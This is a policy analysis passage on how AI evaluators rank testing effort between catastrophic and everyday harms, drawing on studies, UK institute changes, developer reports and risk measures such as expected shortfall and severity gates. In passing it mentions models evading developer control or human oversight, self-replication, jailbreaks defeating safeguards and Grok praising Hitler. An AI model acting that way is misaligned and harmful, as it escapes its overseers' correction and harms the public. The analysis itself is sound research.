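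In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and for choosing targets. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems they link to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza. These systems are not general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, but they point to proposals to use such models for similar work.

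Khlaaf and colleagues also think the focus on weapons produced the wrong rules. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold almost no model had reached at the time. Neither that threshold nor limits on publishing a model's weights would keep personal data out of training sets, which is what they think matters most for targeting and surveillance. This is good evidence that the rules missed military uses, but it leaves open whether policymakers left those uses out deliberately or overlooked them. A government that wanted to keep its armed forces free of such rules would have had a reason to leave those uses out even if it had no fear of bioweapons.

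The strongest recent version of the charge concerns institutions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. On this view, the officials and evaluators who decide what to examine stop looking at problems such as biased hiring software, even if the public cares about them as much as ever.

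### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simplest version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none.

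The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One result in the second experiment pointed towards distraction. The existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In Hoes and Gilardi's larger follow-up experiment with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

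This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines don't distract people, but weaker evidence about years of news coverage. The test also relied on ratings, and someone can rate every harm nine out of ten. An evaluator has to divide a fixed number of hours among harms, so work could shift from one harm to another even if people's concern stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

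### Money and staff

Britain's AI Safety Institute looks like the clearest case of an institution dropping an everyday harm. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead work on the most serious risks, especially those that affect security.

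eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the mandate the institute received in November 2023, which had included social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) focused on the institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, and warned that using frontier AI in national security carries significant risks of its own.

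But the new focus doesn't follow the worst-case rule closely. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, followed by fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and abuse are happening now, and the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Bias lost its place partly to other present harms that the government regards as security matters.

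The effect on the institute's work is also unclear. Kyle said the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement mostly confirmed existing priorities. The government did not say how many people had worked on bias or what they would do next. The renaming shows that a public body excluded a likelier harm from its stated focus, but not how much effort shifted or whether fear of catastrophe caused the shift.

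Evidence about funding elsewhere gives the charge little support. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that public interest had held steady or grown. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Continued funding also doesn't show what those organisations would have received if donors had worried less about extinction.

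Businesses seem to be doing more about everyday harms, if anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that jobs in AI governance grew 17% in 2025 and the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%. But most of these businesses use AI rather than build frontier models, so their policies are weak evidence of what the largest developers choose to test.

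### What developers test and report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, provide the best data on everyday harms. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 means the report contains no evaluation, and 3 means it gives enough detail for readers to understand the results properly. These are the averages for three of the subjects in the third quarter of each year:

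| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Reporting on environmental costs collapsed, while reporting on bias fell sharply and then partly recovered. Each quarter covers a different mix of developers, which could distort these trends, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared each developer with its own earlier reports. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests well for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release.

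These everyday subjects did lose attention. To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that develop models. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Developers also said bias was hard to measure, and one said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. These explanations point to politics, cost and reputation, not to time spent on bioweapons tests.

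Neither the ten interviews nor the counts can rule out that attention to worst cases is crowding out likelier harms. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations of subjects such as biosecurity, so their data can't show whether those tests became more common as reporting on bias shrank. They also measured only what developers published, and a company may still run a test that it has stopped reporting.

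Other counts suggest that public tests neglect catastrophic harms more than everyday ones. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the risks listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

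Question counts are a poor measure of effort, though. Running a multiple-choice question takes almost no work, while a laboratory trial with novices takes months. Well over half of the questions also came from one general knowledge test, MMLU. The six benchmarks leave out the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues' survey of five large developers shows a more even balance. Only OpenAI and Anthropic reported using BBQ, a standard test for social bias, and only they reported using tests from SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

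Stanford HAI found the same pattern in seven leading models. Its table covers nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, including BBQ (bias), Cybench (hacking skill) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge). Developers reported results for only 5 of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 36 of 63 for general capability benchmarks. Public reporting therefore focuses on capability and is sparse for both bias and weapons. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal tests, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

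The best evidence that a focus on severity pushes likelier harms aside comes from the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's bar for severe harm, for example, deliberately excludes many everyday harms. Whether those harms lose attention depends on what the company does about them elsewhere, which the published frameworks don't make clear.

### Two harms that are happening now

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI also saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) reported that OpenAI called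 the suicide figure an "initial analysis".

The 1.2 million are people in possible danger, and the estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made their situation better or worse. Many would have been in crisis even if they had never used it. A ranking by added harm needs to subtract the harm chatbots prevent, such as by persuading someone to call a doctor, from the harm they cause, such as by encouraging despair.

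The yearly number of people is also unknown. If the same people appear every week, it is 1.2 million, and if nobody appears twice, it is about 62 million. To match the 12,000 added deaths a year in Righetti's bioterrorism model, ChatGPT would have to cause a net loss of 1 life per 100 people in the first case, or 1 per 5,200 in the second. No published measurement can show how close the true figure is to either, so evaluators can't yet rank this harm by expected deaths. This uncertainty is a strong reason to study the harm, since a company with the conversation records could narrow the range considerably.

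Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, are even harder to count. Victims may not know the images exist, and those who do may not want to report them. The British government considered the problem serious enough to plan a ban on owning AI tools optimised for making sexual images of children, but that doesn't show how many children are affected.

The available totals cover AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database, whose editors check each case, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An OECD monitor that collects cases from the news automatically was averaging 326 a month by January 2026. That rate equals about 3,900 a year, almost 11 times the database's 2025 total. Stanford HAI, which reports both figures, warns that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases.

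Even a perfect count of incidents would be a poor guide to harm, because one incident might be a single fake photograph and another an app that thousands of people use to make fake nudes of their classmates. Media interest can also raise the count, so the 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 is evidence that reported harm is growing but doesn't measure how fast. To calculate expected harm, an evaluator would have to estimate the number of victims and the damage to each, as the cybercrime studies did with victim surveys.

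### Visible harms get corrected

People who favour testing for catastrophes first have a good reply to the charge that this neglects likelier harms. Everyday harms leave victims, lawsuits and records, which put pressure on companies to correct them. After the Californian teenager Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, his parents sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls that September, and in February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). When the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, its developer, xAI, removed the posts and temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies.

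Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligent AI threatens human existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly, so testing beforehand matters more.

The reply has limits, because correction comes after someone has suffered and depends on people noticing. Companies respond quickly to hateful or embarrassing output because it damages their reputation, and Reuel and colleagues found that sensitive content was the everyday harm that developers reported most consistently. Bias in a hiring system is much less visible, since a rejected applicant rarely learns how the software treated other applicants. Workers who label disturbing material for AI companies are also easy to overlook, and only about 8% of the developers' reports covered their conditions. Civilians in a war zone have even less chance of suing the company whose model helped select a target.

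The argument from feedback therefore justifies giving lower testing priority only to harms that are both visible and correctable, because hidden harms, like catastrophes, give evaluators little warning.

### Tests that serve both

Another reply is that the two kinds of work don't always compete. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Work on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, may serve both aims, because a weakness that lets someone extract instructions for a weapon may also let someone produce abusive images or a convincing scam. This problem is far from solved. In one set of tests that Stanford HAI describes, every model became less safe under such attacks.

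Other tests have almost nothing in common. A trial of laboratory skills, for instance, won't show whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Improvements can also conflict. Stanford HAI reports studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others. Swoboda and colleagues find the charge of distraction largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs remain. For example, removing bias from a training set might do nothing to reduce existential risk.

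They also argue that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is fair evidence that catastrophic risks did not dominate lawmaking then, but it is weak evidence of legislators' priorities in 2026.

### Counting hours as well as shares

Evaluators could check whether their ranking takes testing away from some domains by recording the hours they spend on each. They need the number of hours as well as the percentages. Suppose an institute spends 1,000 hours a year on bias and 1,000 on biological misuse. If new funding raises the biological work to 4,000 hours, bias falls from 50% to 20% of the total but still gets 1,000 hours. If the budget stays fixed and 500 hours move from bias to biological misuse, bias falls only to 25% of the total but loses half its testing.

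The institute should also record the reason for each cut at the time, to distinguish tests that were crowded out because their staff moved to a higher-ranked domain from tests that ended because they gave unreliable results. Developers and government institutes could publish both the hours and the reasons without revealing anything about how to build a weapon. Cuts in domains where victims are unlikely to notice the harm should be examined first, because outsiders are unlikely to find what the missing tests would have found.

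## Combining the two rules into one ranking

An institute could also divide its testing hours using one of several rules that lie between expected harm and worst case. These rules give a large disaster more weight than its expected deaths alone would, but unlike maximin, they still take its probability into account. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 ways of combining an event's probability with its consequences.

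The three invented domains are a useful test of a combined ranking. A has about 500 separate deaths a year, B has a 5% yearly chance of 2,000 deaths, and C has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths. Ranking by expected harm gives the order A, C, B, and ranking by worst case gives C, B, A.

### Raising the death toll to a power

An aversion exponent is a power above one applied to the size of an event, so that one large disaster counts for more than many small ones with the same total. A domain's score is

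$$S = f_1 N_1^k + f_2 N_2^k + \dots + f_n N_n^k$$

Here each *N* is a death toll, each *f* is the expected number of events of that size per year, and *k* is the exponent. With *k* = 1 the score is simply expected deaths. With *k* = 1.2 the scores are:

- **A:** 500 × 1^1.2 = 500
- **B:** 0.05 × 2,000^1.2 ≈ 460
- **C:** 10,000,000^1.2 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 5,000

The order is now C, A, B, which matches neither basic ranking. C overtakes A once *k* passes about 1.06, and B overtakes A at about 1.21, which produces the worst-case order. Raising the exponent by about 0.2 is therefore enough to change the expected-harm ranking into the worst-case ranking.

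An exponent is easier to judge by how much it makes each death count. At *k* = 1.2, a death in Domain C's disaster counts as much as 25 deaths in separate incidents, and at *k* = 2 it counts as much as 10 million. C would tie with A if each death in its disaster counted as much as only 2.5 deaths in separate incidents. Unlike the extra weight on extinction, an exponent raises the score of every event that kills more than one person.

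The score also depends on what counts as one event. If a single fault in a popular chatbot caused all 500 of Domain A's deaths, an evaluator might treat them as one event a year, and A's score at *k* = 1.2 would rise from 500 to about 1,700.

Raising every death toll to the power *k* also makes heavy tails heavier, because it divides the tail exponent by *k*. Terrorist attacks, with a tail exponent of about 1.4, have a finite average death toll, but at *k* = 1.5 the tail exponent of the scores is 0.93 and the average score is infinite without a cap. For a pandemic-class domain with a tail exponent of 0.7, making the largest possible death toll ten times larger doubles expected harm but roughly triples the score at *k* = 1.2. A higher *k* therefore makes the score depend more on the largest possible death toll, which is the figure evaluators know least about.

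Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, draw on several empirical studies to argue that there isn't enough justification for modelling an accident's effect on society with any function of the number of deaths. Part of the reason is that accidents are signals of future trouble, which a formula based on the death toll misses. Such a formula would give Three Mile Island, for example, a score of zero. They would rather model the events likely to follow an accident.

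This is a strong objection to using an exponent to predict how society will react. It is weaker against someone who thinks 10 million deaths at once are worse than 10 million deaths spread out, since that is a moral view, not a prediction. But if a public body aims to save as many lives as possible, using an exponent above one will sometimes lead it to choose an option that saves fewer lives in expectation.

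If a large disaster does extra damage, evaluators can estimate that damage and add it to the harm distribution. For Domain C to match A's expected harm, each direct death would have to come with further harm equivalent to 1.5 deaths, for example because hospitals were overwhelmed. Specialists could at least look for evidence about this further harm, which they can't do for an exponent of 1.06.

### The average of the worst years

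Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst years, here the worst 1%. Domain A's expected shortfall is about 500, because its losses are similar every year. Domain B's disaster happens in 5% of years, so every year in the worst 1% includes one, and the average is 2,000. Domain C's disaster happens in only 1 of every 500 of the worst years, so its average is 10 million divided by 500, or 20,000. The ranking from highest to lowest is C, B, A.

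A simpler measure, value at risk, is the loss that a domain exceeds in only 1% of years. It is zero for Domain C because the disaster happens in far fewer than 1% of years. Expected shortfall is better for ranking AI risks because it includes disasters beyond the cut-off.

Changing the share of years moves the measure between the two basic rules. Averaging over all years gives expected harm, while shrinking the share to 1 year in 50,000 raises Domain C's score to 10 million, its worst case. In this example, any share below 20% gives the order C, B, A, so evaluators get the same ranking whether they choose 1% or 5%. That is an advantage over the exponent, where small changes reorder the domains.

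Ranking by expected shortfall still depends on C's probability, but it requires a less precise estimate than ranking by expected harm. C ranks first as long as its yearly probability is above 1 in 500,000, and it ranks above A as long as that probability is above 1 in 2 million. By expected harm, C ranks above A only if its probability is above 1 in 20,000. An evaluator may be able to defend the claim that C's probability is above 1 in 500,000 without being able to defend any particular figure.

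The measure leaves out harm in ordinary years, so a domain that kills 500 people in its worst years and nobody in the rest would score the same as Domain A, which kills 500 every year.

### Limits on how often large accidents may happen

Regulators of dangerous industrial sites sometimes set limits instead of calculating scores. For each death toll, the limit is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch university textbook chapter, gives the general form:

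$$F(N) \le \frac{b}{N^{\alpha}}$$

*F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least *N* deaths, *b* is the limit on that frequency for accidents with at least one death, and *α* is the slope. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and with a slope of 2, it must be 100 times as rare.

The British criterion comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This sets a single point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn advice for inspectors of major hazard sites, extended the point into a line by assuming a slope of 1. The Dutch line has a slope of 2 and starts from 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents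 with at least one death.

| Deaths | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

These limits are for single industrial sites, so all three invented domains far exceed them. Evaluators could still rank the domains by how far each one exceeds the limit. On the British line, A is at 50,000 times the limit, C at 20,000 times and B at 10,000 times. This matches the order by expected harm, because with a slope of 1 the calculation divides expected deaths by 0.01. On the Dutch line, A is at 500,000 times the limit, B at 200 million times and C at 2 trillion times, which is the worst-case order. When all of a domain's events are the same size, the slope has the same effect as an aversion exponent.

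Most real domains have events of many sizes, and the slope of the limit line determines which of them matter. Terrorism has a tail exponent of 1.4. For an attack 1,000 times larger, the ratio of its frequency to the allowed limit is 16 times lower under the British slope of 1, but 63 times higher under the Dutch slope of 2. Evaluators would therefore concentrate on the common, smaller attacks if they used the British slope and on the largest attacks if they used the Dutch one.

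A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a limit for the whole country, which is closer to what AI evaluators need. The limit applies to the expected number of deaths per year plus three standard deviations. For the invented domains, this total is about 570 for A, 1,400 for B and 134,000 for C, if A's incidents are independent. The limit depends on how voluntary the risk is. It would be 100 deaths a year for a risk like driving, but only one for a risk that people don't choose or benefit from, like living near a factory.

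HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. Its guidance reported that recent research had questioned explicit "scale aversion", and made expected deaths the preferred measure. This is useful evidence against the steeper slope because the regulator had tried a measure with this aversion built in.

The British and Dutch limits also have different legal roles. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) warns that criteria with the same numbers don't necessarily mean the same thing in the two countries. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities have to justify accepting a risk even when it is below the limit. AI evaluators could likewise use a limit to decide which domains need a written explanation, without ranking the domains by that limit alone.

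### Severity gates

A severity gate is the minimum harm that a domain must be able to cause before evaluators consider it. They then rank the remaining domains by likelihood. The gate removes domains that could cause only small harms, and ranking by likelihood stops an unlikely catastrophe from coming first only because of its size.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, contains such a gate. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. The incident must also involve a model evading its developer's or user's control, carrying out a cyberattack or serious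 crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Domain A fails this gate because its 500 deaths happen in separate incidents. If B and C each involve one of the three routes, both pass, and B ranks first because a 5% chance is much higher than 1 in 50,000. Neither basic rule puts B first. If the gate required at least 2,000 deaths instead of 50, B would fail and only C would remain.

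A sharp threshold can produce odd results. A domain that kills 49 people in each of 1,000 incidents a year would miss the threshold, while one that kills 51 people once a century would meet it. The law also doesn't define where one incident ends. If a runaway AI agent stole $2 billion through thousands of scams, lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or thousands. If criminals used AI to run the same scams themselves, the losses would probably fall outside the definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

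The European Union's gate is less rigid. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet the EU's rules on "systemic" risks. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to privacy, mental health or the environment. The code doesn't require the harm to happen in a single incident, so Domain A could qualify if its deaths depended on capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

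After identifying the risks, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each. Under the code, these estimates can take the form of a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate", or a risk matrix, so a developer could follow the code and still make the errors that Cox found in matrices. Neither SB 53 nor the code includes an instruction to rank the qualifying risks, so an evaluator who ranked them by likelihood would be adding a second step.

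### How developers justify their choices

Developers also use gates to choose which risks to monitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published frameworks of 12 companies. Nine monitor between two and four risk domains, but most companies don't explain why they prioritised some risks and excluded others. None of the companies publishes probability or severity scores for ranking the risks it has identified, or defines its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

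OpenAI and Meta come closest to an explicit gate. They list criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, severe and new, but don't explain why the excluded domains fail them. Cohere, by contrast, says it excludes autonomous and self-replicating AI because the studies of its likelihood are methodologically immature. A developer that follows the EU code can't exclude loss of control on those grounds, because the code requires it to assess that risk.

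Cohere had the lowest overall score in the comparison (8%) but the highest for prioritising severe and probable risks (75%). It rates the likelihood and severity of different harms in words, from low to very high. So a company can explain its priorities clearly even if the rest of its framework is thin. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, although it doesn't seem to connect the result to particular scenarios.

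The comparison covers only what companies wrote in these documents. Some may keep better records internally, but outsiders can't check a ranking that a company doesn't publish. The comparison also used an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Fixed shares of effort

Evaluators working from a single list, whichever rule produces it, tend to start at the top and stop when the money runs out. They could instead divide their hours into fixed shares. For example, half could go to the domains with the highest expected harm, 30% to those with the worst plausible disasters, and 20% to short tests in domains that nobody has examined.

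Splitting the effort can be better even for someone who cares only about expected harm. Suppose that in each invented domain, the first 200 hours of testing lead to safeguards that remove 10% of the expected harm, and the next 800 hours remove another 5% at a steady rate. An institute that spends 1,000 hours on Domain A prevents 75 expected deaths a year. If it spends 200 hours on each domain and the remaining 400 on A, it prevents 92.5, with 80 (50 + 10 + 20) from the first 200 hours in each domain and 12.5 from the extra 400 on A.

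Fixed shares also limit the damage from a bad estimate. If new evidence raised Domain C's probability from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 15,000, C would overtake A by expected harm, and an institute that funded only the top domain would move all its staff. With fixed shares, at least some of the work would continue. People who disagree about the right rule may also agree more easily on a split.

The main drawback is that some tests are worthless unless evaluators finish them, so an institute with little money might do better to complete one laboratory trial than to start three. The percentages are also a matter of judgement, and a team may come to feel entitled to its share even after its tests stop producing findings. Shares work best when each one is large enough to pay for a complete test and has an end date.

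### A procedure for ranking

Evaluators should choose their rules and settings before they score anything. Otherwise they could keep adding rules until their favourite domain came first. They should then rank the domains under every rule and record what each leader's place depends on. For the invented domains, the result would be:

| Rule | Order | The leader stays first as long as |
|---|---|---|
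| Expected harm | A, C, B | C's yearly probability is below 1 in 20,000 |
| Aversion exponent of 1.2 | C, A, B | C's probability is above about 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | C, B, A | C's probability is above 1 in 500,000 |
| Frequency limit with a slope of 2 | C, B, A | C's probability is above 1 in 500 million |
| Gate at more than 50 casualties, then likelihood | B, C (A excluded) | The gate is below 2,000 and B is likelier than C |
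| Worst case | C, B, A | C clears the plausibility bar |

C leads four of the six lists, but all four give extra weight to large disasters, so counting them would only show which kind of rule the evaluator had included most often. The last column is more useful. It shows that under expected shortfall, C comes first whether its probability is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 200,000, so people who disagree about the figure don't need to settle it. Under expected harm, C comes second at the higher probability and last at the lower one.

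The next step is to keep every domain that ranks first under at least one rule. Here that keeps all three, but applying six rules to the AI panel's 24 risks would leave at most six, apart from ties. Evaluators should also keep any domain whose gap from first place could be due to error in the estimates. Otherwise they might drop a domain that came a close second under every rule.

Each remaining domain then gets enough hours for at least one complete test. Evaluators can divide the leftover hours by fixed shares, with larger shares for domains where another test could change a decision. For every domain they drop, they should record the assumption behind its low rank, such as a gate that excludes harm from separate incidents, so that others can challenge it.

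Finally, the ranking needs a revision date. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Samwald and colleagues also set a 12-month limit, but require an earlier review if, for example, a serious incident occurs or a model's capabilities change materially. Evaluators should use both a date and such triggers, because AI can reach a dangerous ability years before forecasters expect. This may have happened with the ability assumed in the computer worm survey.
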